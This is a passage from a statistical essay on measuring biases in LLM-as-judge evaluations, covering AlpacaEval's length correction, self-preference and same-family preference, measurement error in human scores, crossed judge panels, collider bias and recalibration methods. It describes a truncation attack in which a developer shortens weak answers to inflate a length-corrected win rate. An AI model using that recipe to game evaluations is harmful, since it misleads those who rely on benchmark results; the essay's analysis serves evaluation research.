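Here logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. The terms are:

- θₘ is the model term, a constant for how much better or worse m is than the baseline.
- φₘ × tanh(Δ / s) is the length term. Δ is the length of m's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function flattens out, from 0.76 at one standard deviation to 0.96 at two, so each further stretch of text matters less.
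- ψₘ × γₓ is the instruction term. γₓ is how hard instruction x is for the baseline, and ψₘ is how much this matters when m is the opponent.

Dubois and colleagues estimate γₓ once, from all the models on the leaderboard together. They then fit the other three parameters for each model separately, so that adding a new model does not change anyone else's score. To get the corrected win rate, they delete the length term and average what is left over the 805 instructions:

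Corrected win rate = 100 × average over x of logistic[θₘ + ψₘ × γₓ]

The length-adjusted win rate is a controlled direct effect with the mediator, the length difference, set to zero for every item. Ignoring the instruction term, a model with θ = −0.4 and φ = 0.8 whose answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's has a raw win rate of logistic(−0.4 + 0.8 × 0.76), or about 55%. Without the length term, its win rate is logistic(−0.4), or about 40%.

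The correction made the leaderboard harder to game. The baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was prompted to be as concise as possible and 64.3% when it was prompted to give as much detail as possible. After correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. Models with short answers gained the most. Claude 3 Opus rose from 29.0% to 40.4%, while several preference-trained open models that wrote long answers did worse. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

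The improvement varied more across models than the headline figures suggest. For an older GPT-4 model, the gap in win rate between the concise and verbose prompts was 13.8 points before correction and 12.2 points after. The correction also roughly doubled that model's win rates, so the gap shrank more in relative terms, which is how Dubois and colleagues measure it. Averaged over the models they tested, the relative spread fell from about 25% to 10%. The remaining gap may mean that the correction is too weak, or a model that has to be concise may leave out things the reader needs, in which case the gap should remain.

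### Length also carries content

Dubois and colleagues call length a "confounder" in some passages and a "mediator" in others. In the comparison between models it is a mediator, since an answer's length has no effect on which model wrote it. The conditions for identifying a controlled direct effect therefore apply. One holds by design, because all models answer the same instructions. The analyst also needs to measure every common cause of length and verdict. The instruction term covers some of these causes, but not the content of the individual answer, which matters because an answer that deals with more of the question is usually both longer and better.

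A made-up case shows how much this can matter. The judge ignores length and gives 0.05 more support for each extra correct point in an answer. Model m averages two more points per answer than the baseline, so its average support is 0.60 rather than 0.50, and all of that 0.10 advantage is deserved. Each point takes 50 words, and both models write the same amount of filler on average. Across questions, the difference in points has a standard deviation of 2 (100 words), and the difference in filler has a standard deviation of 100 words.

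A linear regression of support on length will then associate each extra word with 0.0005 more support. Model m's answers are 100 words longer on average, so the regression predicts support of 0.55 at equal length. This adjustment removes half of the advantage m deserves, even though the judge has no length bias to correct. The prediction is still accurate for questions where the two answers happen to be equally long. Model m averages 0.55 on those questions because it made fewer points than usual or the baseline wrote more filler.

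Statisticians call it over-control when an analyst adjusts for a variable that carries part of the effect they wanted to keep. Adjusting for familiarity can cause the same problem in an estimate of same-family preference. The example also shows that "the same length" is ambiguous. The regression estimate of m's advantage is 0.05, but the advantage would still be 0.10 if someone equalized the answers by adding filler to the shorter one, and zero if they did it by adding or removing points.

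There is good evidence that answer length and content are correlated in practice. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), which studies judges of answers about images, notes that more informative answers are usually longer, and therefore measures bias towards informativeness and bias towards length side by side. It measures length bias as the judge's accuracy when the correct answer is longer minus its accuracy when the correct answer is shorter. This requires labels for which answer is correct, but it does not treat every preference for a longer answer as a mistake.

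Longer text can also have worse content. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), a judge compared pairs of written reasoning in which both sides had reached the correct answer. Reasoning from the paper's own method won 82.7% of the time when it was much shorter than its rival and 20.0% when it was much longer. The paper's explanation, that short reasoning was direct and long reasoning tended to wander, is plausible, but a judge that simply preferred shorter reasoning would produce the same win rates. Telling these explanations apart requires a separate measure of quality, and a length-controlled regression without one would attribute the whole pattern to length.

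### Agreement with human rankings, and the truncation attack

Dubois and colleagues' main evidence that the correction works is that it raises the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. This is a good reason to use the corrected leaderboard to predict how people will rank models, but it is weak evidence that the method has isolated a direct effect. The comparison covers 38 models, and the bootstrap p-value for the improvement is 0.07. Rank correlation also cannot detect errors that leave the order unchanged, such as halving every model's deserved advantage. And Arena voters may themselves like long answers, as Dubois and colleagues acknowledge. If they do, a perfect estimate of the effect that bypasses length should not match their votes perfectly.

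A cruder correction, which divided the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference, achieved half the gain, with a correlation of 0.96 with human votes. Because this formula has no causal model behind it, a higher correlation does not prove causal identification.

The paper's test of an attack shows more clearly what goes wrong when quality drives length. A cheating developer could cut every answer down to a few characters, except those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. Because the short answers lose and the full-length ones win, a regression finds a huge effect of length and predicts that the model would do very well if all its answers were as long as the baseline's. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-corrected rate was 25.9%.

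Their defence is a penalty on large values of φₘ, which makes the fitting procedure attribute poor performance to the model first and to length only if that is not enough. With the penalty, the attack yields 12.2%, down from 25.9% but still more than three times the raw figure. They found that the penalty had almost no effect on honest models. But it shrinks the length effect whatever its source, and does not separate out the part that comes from content. The attack exaggerates a relationship that exists in ordinary answers, where a model with little information about a question may also write a short answer.

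### How researchers have handled length since

Recent papers still control for length. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same kind of equation and describes it as removing length "as a confounding factor". *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) uses a related regression to find which features of a text judges prefer. For each feature, it estimates how much the chance of winning changes when the feature goes from negative to positive with the length difference held fixed. If a feature requires extra words, as giving examples does, the estimate excludes any benefit that comes with those words. Excluding that benefit is appropriate if the extra words are padding, but it is over-control if they are the examples themselves.

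Another option is to discard pairs that differ in length. *reWordBench* (2025) tested whether a more robust reward model also led to better answers, and checked the result by keeping only pairs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens. Its method still won, with win rates of 58%, 57% and 52% in three settings. This approach avoids having to guess the shape of the length effect, but it left only 100 to 250 pairs in each setting and does not control for content. In the made-up case above, it would return the same 0.55 as the regression.

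A better method tests whether the judge rewards length more than people do. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on rating how appropriately language learners phrase requests, subtracts the human score from the judge's score and regresses the difference on length. Polite requests contain extra supporting phrases, so good ones tend to be longer, and human scores should rise somewhat with length. In the tutorial's simulated data, length correlated at 0.38 with human scores and 0.56 with the judge's. For each standard deviation of length (about ten words), the judge added 0.23 points more than the human raters did. The method counts only this excess as bias. It needs human scores for the same texts, and any flaws in those scores carry over to the estimate.

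### Human scores as the measure of quality

The same approach can be used on self-preference. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 prompts, mostly questions and summarization tasks, which gave 5,364 answers. The same nine models then acted as judges. Three trained annotators also scored every answer on six dimensions, including helpfulness, completeness and faithfulness to the source, and the average of the three served as the measure of quality. The regression for a judge's score J is:

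J = α + δ + β × H + γ × Own + λ × Family + η + error

H is the human score, and β is how closely the judge follows it. α is a constant, δ is the judge's general leniency and η is a shift for each dimension. Own is 1 if the judge wrote the answer, and Family is 1 if a different model from the judge's family wrote it. γ is self-preference and λ is same-family preference. Each judge has its own δ, β and γ, and each family has its own λ. In the paper's illustration, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If the human score is 0.5, the judge gives 0.40 to another model's answer and 0.65 to its own.

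Including δ and β fixes problems with simpler methods. Comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with its scores for other models' answers confuses bias with quality, and comparing its scores for its own answers with human scores confuses bias with leniency. Even so, γ is "direct" only in the sense that it covers every route from authorship to score that bypasses quality as the annotators saw it. For example, the judge may recognize its own style, find the text familiar, or share the text's mistakes.

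GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human ratings justified. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. All the GPT and Claude judges favoured other models from their own family, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, but so were the gaps between models. Judges gave nearly every model an average between 0.90 and 1.0, and the averages for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by only 0.02, about the size of the self-preference.

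Spiliopoulou and colleagues checked these results in several ways:

- They replaced the straight-line relationship between human and judge scores with a flexible curve, and then with a model for ordered categories.
- They dropped the answers of the two weakest models. Self-preference fell slightly for every judge, but remained significant for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
- They replaced the human scores with scores from AI judges of a family that they had left out of the rest of the analysis.
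- They added the length of the answer. Judges did give longer answers higher scores, but the association practically vanished once the human scores were in the equation, and the estimates of self-preference barely moved.

In these data, most of the apparent preference for length is a preference for something that human raters also reward. An analyst who adjusted for length alone would have treated all of it as bias and removed it. This result is also relevant to AlpacaEval.

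### What a noisy measure of quality does

Human scores measure quality imperfectly, and in this regression even random errors in them cause a systematic mistake. Let Q be an answer's true quality, and let the human score be H = Q + e, where e is random error unrelated to quality or authorship. The reliability r is the share of the variation in H, among answers from the same group, that comes from Q. Suppose the judge is unbiased, so its score is b × Q plus separate noise, and suppose the judge's own answers are higher in true quality by d on average.

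1. The judge scores its own answers bd higher than the others, which is exactly what they deserve.
2. Within each group, only a fraction r of the variation in H reflects quality. The regression therefore estimates the slope of J on H as br rather than b.
3. The human scores of the two groups differ by d on average, because random errors cancel out over many answers. The regression accounts for br × d of the judge's gap.
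4. The rest, bd − brd = b(1 − r)d, becomes the coefficient on Own.

An unbiased judge will thus appear to favour itself by b(1 − r)d. Suppose b = 0.8, r = 0.5, and the judge's own answers are better by half a point on a five-point scale (d = 0.5). The judge scores them 0.4 higher, the regression explains 0.2 of this, and the other 0.2 looks like self-preference. Collecting more answers would only narrow the confidence interval around the same wrong number. If the judge's own answers are worse than average, d is negative, and an unbiased judge will appear biased against itself.

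A reliability of 0.5 is realistic for *Play Favorites*. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), averages 0.28 across the six dimensions. That figure describes single raters, and the average of three raters is more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula puts the reliability of that average at 3 × 0.28 / (1 + 2 × 0.28), or about 0.54. It gives 0.73 for helpfulness and completeness, where alpha is 0.47, but only 0.33 for logical robustness, where alpha is 0.14. These figures are rough because alpha is not exactly the within-group reliability that the derivation requires.

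Spiliopoulou and colleagues defend their annotations by pointing out that alpha is known to be misleading when most scores are the same. All three annotators agreed 81% of the time, and 91% of the scores fell within the range that a more expert team gave to a subset of the answers. These figures suggest that the annotators worked carefully, but they don't show that the regression is sound, because it depends on how much of the variation in scores is real. If every annotator gave full marks to every answer, agreement would be 100%, but the regression couldn't use the scores to adjust for quality. When nearly all answers are good, a few careless ratings can make up much of the remaining variation.

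The error could be as large as the effect. With b = 0.8 and r = 0.54, a judge whose answers are better than the others by 0.04 would show a spurious self-preference of about 0.015, compared with biases of around 0.02 in the study. The pattern also looks suspicious, since the strong models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet appear to favour themselves, while the weak Llama 3 8B appears to be biased against itself.

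But noise does not explain all of the study's results. Llama 3 8B's harshness towards itself comes mainly from its scores for faithfulness, where the human raters saw hardly any difference between the models, so d and the spurious part of the estimate should both be close to zero. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the older models, favours itself, but noise would have pushed its estimate down if its answers are below average. The high self-preference of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on logical correctness also fits a little poorly with noise as the main cause, because the annotators agreed better on that dimension than on three of the others.

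Spiliopoulou and colleagues say that variable human scores could inflate their estimates, and cite the check with AI reference scores as reassurance. This check is less reassuring than it seems because AI scores are also an imperfect measure of quality, and the error has the same sign whenever r is below 1. A reference with a reliability of 0.7 would still turn the 0.4-point gap from the earlier example into 0.12 points of spurious bias. AI references can also share the judge's biases, which would hide them, so the human-based and AI-based estimates might agree because errors offset each other.

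The paper's data would allow a better analysis. The average human scores give a good estimate of d, and the disagreement among the three annotators gives an estimate of r, so an analyst could calculate b(1 − r)d for each judge and subtract it. The paper uses ordinary least squares, which makes no such correction. Even this correction would not account for preferences that people and judges do not share. If a judge scores short answers higher than the annotators do, and its own answers are short, the regression will show self-preference even if the judge only prefers brevity.

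### Other models as the measure of quality

Human scores are expensive, so some studies use other models' judgments instead. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes the DBG score, which is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate that a panel of "gold" judges gives the same answers. The panel consists of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and the paper tests judges from other model families. In one pairing, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B's, while Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%. The gold panel gave them 54.5%, so if anything Qwen underrated its own answers, even though it rated them higher than Llama did.

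The method assumes that the biases of the gold judges are small or cancel out. On 100 pairs of answers, the panel agreed with human annotators 74% of the time. The overall win rates were close, at 66% and 63%, so the panel's errors mostly cancelled for that pair of models, though they might not for others.

A more serious problem is that the DBG score has no equivalent of β, so it doesn't separate incompetence from bias. The smallest Qwen judge, with half a billion parameters, scored 41.7 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for a version with 14 billion. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models have less self-preference, but a judge that chose at random could also score 41.7. It would give its own answers a win rate of 50%, and they might deserve to win only 8.3% of the time. A tiny model whose answers are compared with those of a 70-billion-parameter model may well be in roughly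 this position. The recommendation to use larger judges is still sound, but it isn't clear from the figures how much of the difference is favouritism.

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models respond safely to prompts that involve risks to children, with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges. It checks for self-preference without a reference score, using a logistic regression on 7,489 individual verdicts. The regression has terms for each judge's strictness, each responding model's overall failure rate, and whether the judge and the response come from the same family. The same-family coefficient was −0.350, so the odds of an "unacceptable" verdict were about 30% lower for same-family responses. A judge that would otherwise reject 30% of a model's responses would reject about 23% if they came from its own family. The number of verdicts fits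 500 prompts, five models and three judges, so "same family" here in effect means the judge's own responses.

The regression does not include a measure of response quality. This omission matters less because the three judges scored the same responses, so differences in quality cannot explain why one judge scored a response higher than another did. However, the coefficient cannot separate favouritism from a difference in standards. If a developer has trained a model to hold a particular view of how to talk to a distressed teenager, the model will follow that view both when it answers and when it judges. It will be lenient towards its own responses even though it is not responding to authorship, and whether that is a bias depends on whether the view is right.

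### Recalibration without a causal claim

Someone who only wants more accurate verdicts may not need to know why the judge errs. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes CaLLM, a method that makes a judge's confidence match human preferences within many groups of comparisons at once, which is called multicalibration. Suppose that, in comparisons where only the first answer comes from the judge's own model family, the judge is about 80% confident that the first answer is better, but people prefer it only 70% of the time. CaLLM lowers the judge's confidence to 70% in those cases and makes similar corrections for every other group and confidence level where it finds a gap.

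The user does not have to list the groups in advance. CaLLM uses the judge's original confidence and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ to search for kinds of comparison in which the judge makes systematic errors. It can only correct errors that can be detected from this summary. Listing the groups reduced the remaining length-related error by about another third on average.

The paper tests CaLLM on five collections of comparisons, four labelled with human preferences and one with verified judgments of correctness. The median reduction in error across collections was about 64% for error related to answer order, 60% for length and 46% for model family. None of the alternatives tested, including the AlpacaEval length control, had a median reduction above about 22% for length. CaLLM's accuracy was on average 4.6 percentage points higher than the uncorrected judge's. The comparison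 with length control is somewhat unfair because the two methods have different aims. CaLLM learns from each collection's labels and is scored against labels of the same kind. Length control predicts the judge's verdict if the answers were equally long, so its predictions should differ from the labels when a collection's labels favour longer answers, for good reasons or bad.

The CaLLM paper states that its method does not identify whether an attribute such as length or family influences the judge. The method therefore avoids most of the assumptions that the regressions need. It can correct an error associated with length whether length is a mediator, a confounder or a stand-in for content, as long as the human labels are right on average. If the labels unduly favour long answers, the corrected judge will too.

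The disadvantage appears when conditions change. Suppose a judge overrates its own family's answers because it finds their wording predictable, and CaLLM learns to lower their scores by the right amount. If the family's next model writes less predictably, the judge will no longer overrate it, but CaLLM will still lower its scores, so they will be too low until someone collects new human labels.

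## Panels in which every judge rates every model

Regressions that adjust for answer quality need a measure of quality, and errors in that measure can look like bias. A crossed panel, in which every judge rates every model, lets the analyst avoid this problem by comparing different judges' ratings of the same answer.

### Row and column comparisons

The four-family experiment by Awuni and colleagues is a crossed panel with 194 prompts. For each prompt, the four families' answers form six pairs, and each of the four judges saw every pair in both orders, which gives 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. The researchers averaged the two orders, so when the winner changed with the order, each answer received half a win.

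Let P(j, c) be the average support that judge j gives to answers from family c:

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b(c) + γ(j, c)

Here b(c) is the strength of family c according to the panel as a whole, and γ(j, c) is the extra support that c receives from judge j. The b terms add up to zero, as do the γ terms in each row (one judge) and each column (one candidate family). The equation needs no term for a judge's generosity, because a judge can raise one answer in a pair only by lowering the other. Same-family preference for family f is γ(f, f).

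The obvious way to estimate it is to stay within a judge's row, and subtract the support it gives the other three families from the support it gives its own. The terms in a row add up to zero, so the other three families average −1/3 of the own-family value, and the result is:

Row difference = 4/3 × [b(f) + γ(f, f)]

This still contains the family's strength, b(f). Awuni and colleagues therefore stay within a column. They take the support that family f receives from its own judge and subtract the average support it receives from the other three judges. All four cells contain the same b(f), which cancels:

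Column difference = 4/3 × γ(f, f)

The published averages show how much the choice matters.

| Family | Own judge's support for it | Own judge's support for the other three | Other judges' support for it | Row difference | Column difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
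| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

Calculated by columns, the lift is the same for Qwen and Yi. The correlation between lift and the families' general strength is −0.24, compared with 0.95 for the row differences. A correlation across four points is weak evidence, but here the algebra explains the change.

All four corrected lifts are positive, from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, and the overall lift is 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). A same-family judge differs from the whole panel's average by only three quarters of this, about 5 points. The rest arises because the other judges favour their own families at this family's expense. The overall lift is larger than most gaps between adjacent models in the top ten of the AlpacaEval leaderboard, although the two scales are not strictly comparable.

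The overall lift needs no correction for candidate strength as long as every family is both a judge and a candidate, because the b terms then cancel. If a judge is dropped, they no longer do. Awuni and colleagues report that the lift falls to 3.7 points without the Qwen judge, and take this as a sign that the families contribute unequally. But most of the fall again comes from candidate quality. Qwen's strong answers now appear only in the other-family cells, which lowers the difference by about 2.8 points. Adding this back gives a lift of about 6.5 points, almost the same as with the Qwen judge included.

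### Judges that respond to quality unequally

The column comparison removes a difference in quality only if all judges respond to quality equally strongly. A judge that cannot tell good answers from bad will give every family about 0.50. If its own family is weak, the other judges will give that family less than 0.50, so the judge will appear to favour it.

Yi's lift could arise because its judge is poor at telling better answers from worse ones. Yi wrote the weakest answers, and the other judges gave them 0.421. A Yi judge with no preference between answers would have given them 0.50, a lift of 0.079. The actual judge gave them 0.497, a lift of 0.076. A strong family can show a lift for the opposite reason. If Qwen's judge is unusually good at spotting better answers, and Qwen writes better answers, it will score them higher than the other judges do. Both cases are plausible given Chen and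 colleagues' finding that models which solve a task well also judge it well.

Gemma's lift is harder to explain like this. The Gemma judge scored Gemma answers at 0.543, while the other judges scored them below one half. It also reversed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs when the answers swapped places. Random inconsistency cannot produce that figure, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability p each time reverses with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. A strong preference for one position could produce it, since a judge that picked the first answer 88% of the time regardless of content would match Gemma's rate. Reversed pairs count as half a win each, so all of the judge's preference for its own family comes from the remaining fifth of pairs, where it must have chosen Gemma answers roughly 70% of the time.

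One could test for unequal sensitivity by giving each judge its own slope on quality, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues did in their regression. Awuni and colleagues' regressions include a constant for each judge but no such slope.

### The human labels, and why the coefficient rose

Awuni and colleagues also checked their result against human labels, using 248 pairs on which two annotators had agreed. They ran a logistic regression of each judge's support on same-family status. The same-family coefficient was 0.370, and it rose to 0.382 when they added the human label, so the label did not account for any of the effect.

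This outcome was almost certain because all four judges saw every labelled pair. The human label was therefore the same for the same-family judge as for the others, and a variable that does not differ between the groups cannot confound the comparison. For the same reason, noise in the label does not create the spurious self-preference that it can create in an uncrossed regression. A more informative test would measure whether a judge's extra support for its own family goes to the answers that people preferred. If so, the judge may simply be better than the others at recognizing what is good about those answers.

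The small rise from 0.370 to 0.382 is what one would expect from non-collapsibility. In logistic models, adding a variable that predicts the outcome changes the other coefficients even when there is no confounding. Suppose an other-family answer has support of 0.10 in half of all comparisons and 0.90 in the other half. A same-family author doubles the odds in both cases, which raises support to 0.18 and 0.95. Average support then rises from 0.50 to 0.565, which is an odds ratio of 1.30. A regression that includes the type of comparison gives a coefficient of 0.69 (the logarithm of 2), and one that omits it gives 0.26. Both are correct, because the first describes the effect within each type of comparison and the second describes the effect on support averaged over both types.

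*Making apples from oranges* (Daniel, Zhang and Farewell, 2020) gives a more extreme case, in which a randomized treatment multiplies the odds by 10 for every individual but by about 1.6 in the population. The shift is usually much smaller. *Collapsibility in case-control studies* (Pearce, 2026) describes a hypothetical cohort in which an exposure doubles the risk of disease for both men and women. The odds ratio is 2.43 before adjustment for sex and 2.50 after it. The risk ratio is 2.00 both times, because risk ratios and risk differences do not have this problem. Lifts in percentage points do not have it either, so they are safer to compare across analyses.

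### Familiarity and the 61% reduction

Awuni and colleagues measured familiarity as the log-probability of an answer minus that of its rival, over the first 400 characters. Same-family answers are more familiar to the judge, by 0.69 in average log-probability per token. When familiarity was added to a regression that already controlled for strength, style and length, the same-family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. In a close comparison, this reduces the extra support for same-family answers from about 7.5 points to about 3.

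Awuni and colleagues call the 61% reduction descriptive and warn against concluding that familiarity mediates that share of the bias, because a common cause could make a text both easier to predict and better liked. They also mention non-collapsibility, but that normally pushes a coefficient away from zero when a predictor is added, so it is unlikely to explain the reduction.

The idea that familiarity explains self-preference comes from *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025; first released in 2024). In the study, eight models from Chatbot Arena judged pairs of answers that people had already voted on. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer.

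To find out why models do this, Wataoka and colleagues sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Four of the six models they could test favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, those four also treated their own answers much like other answers. They conclude that the bias is a preference for low perplexity. But they could not test this explanation on GPT-4, the model with the largest bias, because its perplexities were not available.

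### How a collider produces the same numbers

Both studies hold familiarity fixed and look at how much preference is left. A linear example shows how this can mislead. Let G be 1 for a same-family answer and 0 otherwise, and let U be an unmeasured trait of the text, such as clarity, that is unrelated to G. Familiarity F and the verdict V are:

F = 0.69 × G + U

V = 0.30 × G + 0.265 × U

Familiarity does not appear in the second equation. It has no effect on the verdict, and the whole family effect of 0.30 is direct. To see what a regression of V on G and F would find, replace U with F − 0.69 × G:

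V = 0.30 × G + 0.265 × (F − 0.69 × G) = 0.117 × G + 0.265 × F

Adjusting for familiarity cuts the group coefficient by 61%, from 0.30 to 0.117, and familiarity looks like a strong predictor of the verdict. This happens because familiarity is a collider, meaning that family and clarity both increase it. Among equally familiar answers, those from the judge's own family tend to be less clear, because part of their familiarity comes from being in the same family. The judge rates them lower for being unclear, which hides most of its direct preference for them.

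The final equation could also describe the real mechanism, with a judge that rewards familiarity at 0.265 and family at 0.117. The two versions would generate the same data, however large the sample. But rewriting the same-family answers to be as unfamiliar as the others, without making them less clear, would reduce the gap to 0.117 if familiarity is a mediator and leave it at 0.30 if it is a collider.

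The error can go in either direction. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about epidemiological studies that adjust for a mediator that shares an unmeasured cause with the outcome. Suppose U is the use of stock phrases, which make a text more predictable but make the judge's verdict less favourable. If U's coefficient in the verdict is −0.265, adjusting for familiarity raises the group coefficient from 0.30 to 0.483.

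The example also weakens the argument from perplexity bins. If the judge weighted clarity at 0.435 rather than 0.265, the gap between equally familiar answers would be zero, even though the direct effect would still be 0.30. A judge that treats its own answers the same as other models' answers of equal perplexity may therefore still have a direct preference for its own.

Other studies find that self-preference remains when answers are similarly familiar to the judge. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had judges decide whether answers met specific criteria. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate for failures from other model families, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Among the quarter of answers that each judge found most predictable, the ratio was 1.48 for code,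 1.03 for medical conversations and 0.94 for following instructions. The small medical excess could reflect differences in familiarity within that quarter, where a judge's own answers may still be the most predictable. The code figure is harder to explain this way, though its confidence interval is wide, from 1.10 to 2.61.

Preferences between languages show something similar. *Fairness or Fluency* (2026) finds only a modest correlation, of −0.3 to −0.4, between judges' preferences and the difference in perplexity. At the same difference in perplexity, a judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one. These comparisons also hold familiarity fixed, so a collider could distort them. The experiment by Chae and colleagues avoids this problem because familiarity cannot explain why changing the author label shifts the score of an identical text.

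A crossed panel allows a better test than the one behind the 61%. The analyst can compare judges on the same pair of answers and check whether those that find one answer more predictable also support it more. This comparison removes the effect of any trait, such as clarity, that all judges reward equally. The regression by Awuni and colleagues did not, because it had a constant for each candidate family but not for each pair of answers. Even the stricter test would leave the effect of traits that particular judges both reward and find predictable, such as a format that one developer used heavily in training. Awuni and colleagues say that ruling these out would require varying predictability while holding quality fixed.

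### A medical panel that ranks answers

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, apply the column comparison to newer models. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked. The same eight models then ranked all eight answers to each question from best to worst, without being told who wrote them. The main measure is:

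Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

A lower rank is better, so a positive value means self-preference. The average was 1.22 positions (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26), and all eight judges had positive values. Removing the scoring criteria from the prompt gave an average of 1.26, and naming the author of each answer reduced self-preference by only about 0.09. In a second test, the models ranked simulated patient consultations, and the average was between 0.53 and 0.62, depending on conversation length.

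Ansari and colleagues also report how often each judge placed its own answer above a competitor's, so readers can calculate the average rank each judge gave itself.

| Judge | Rank it gave its own answer | Rank from the other judges | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

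The Opus figure is almost as high as it could be. The other judges already placed its answers second on average, so even a judge that always ranked itself first could gain only one position. This makes it hard to compare the size of the bias across judges. The two Qwen figures could come from judges that are slightly worse at telling answers apart, since the Qwen models' answers were the weakest and random ranking would place them at 4.5 on average. Neither objection applies to GPT-5.6 Sol. It ranked its own answers near the top, while the other judges put them near the middle, where a judge that couldn't tell answers apart well would also put them.

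Rubric scores do not have to add up to a fixed total, so a comparison of different judges' scores for the same model also reflects how strict each judge is in general. Ranks remove this effect, as pairwise choices do. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.22 positions higher.

Judges disagreed with the rest of the panel about their own answers, but the comparison can't show which side is right because physicians had not finished reviewing the answers when the paper appeared.

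The study also found that judges ranked the two answers from their own model family an average of 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues say they cannot separate family preference from self-preference in this result, because half of the same-family verdicts are a model's verdicts on its own answers. The average would be 1.27 whether judges favoured both answers equally or favoured their own by 2.54 positions and the other model's not at all.

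The two published averages together help separate a model's preference for its own answers from its preference for its sibling's. Let s be the advantage that a model gives its own answer, and t the advantage it gives its sibling's, both relative to judges from other families. If every judge has equal weight, the family result means that (s + t) / 2 = 1.27. The other seven judges in Answer Rank Bias include one sibling, so s − t/7 = 1.22. Together these give s ≈ 1.4 and t ≈ 1.2. If judges favoured only their own answers, the family figure would have been about 0.6. This suggests that most of the preference extends to the sibling model, though it does not show whether the siblings share a style, a standard of quality or some way of recognizing each other. Pombal and colleagues avoid this calculation by leaving the judge's own answers out of their family measure.

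### Errors that the whole panel shares

A column comparison detects only differences between judges. If all four judges in a panel like long answers, families that write long answers will have a higher b(c), and the bias will pass for quality. The CARE method of Zhao and colleagues tries to remove shared errors of this kind. Its version for numerical scores works as follows:

1. It computes the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores. An entry near zero means that two judges' scores are unrelated once the other judges' scores are known.
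2. It splits this matrix into S − L. The matrix S is mostly zeros and captures direct links between particular judges. The matrix L captures a few hidden factors that move many judges at once.
3. It extracts the factors from L, with weights for how strongly each one affects each judge.
4. It labels the strongest factor as quality and combines the scores using that factor's weights.

For yes-or-no verdicts and preferences, a second version sorts the judges into three groups that are independent of one another given the hidden factors. It then recovers the factors from the products of the three groups' scores.

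Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 data sets with panels of 11 to 20 small models. It had the lowest error on all six scoring tasks, and one of its two versions had the best accuracy on five of the other six. Its largest improvement, 26.8%, was over majority voting. Simple averaging also did much better than voting on that data set, and CARE's error was about 9% lower than that of simple averaging. In a more direct test of bias, adding a fake citation to an answer shifted CARE's combined score by 0.23 points and the simple average by 0.33.

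CARE's guarantees for numerical scores require the hidden factors to be independent of one another. Quality and length often depend on each other, so the factor that CARE labels as quality may include some of the judges' preference for length.

The guarantees also require the factors' weights to be orthogonal, meaning that each judge's weight on quality times its weight on length, summed over all judges, is zero. If every judge gives quality a positive weight, some must give length a positive weight and others a negative one. A length bias that all the judges share breaks this condition. In the extreme case, every judge's score is quality plus half of length plus noise. The scores then depend on quality and length only through that sum, so no method can separate the two from the scores alone. A small set of human ratings can help CARE identify which factor is quality, but cannot enable it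 to split a factor that combines quality and length.

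## Observational studies of peer review and essay scoring

In a crossed panel, the researcher decides which judge sees which answer. In studies of real peer review and student essays, authors differ in training, field and first language, reviewers decide for themselves whether to use an AI model, and none of this is randomly assigned. The analyst must choose which of these differences to adjust for, and the meaning of the result depends on that choice.

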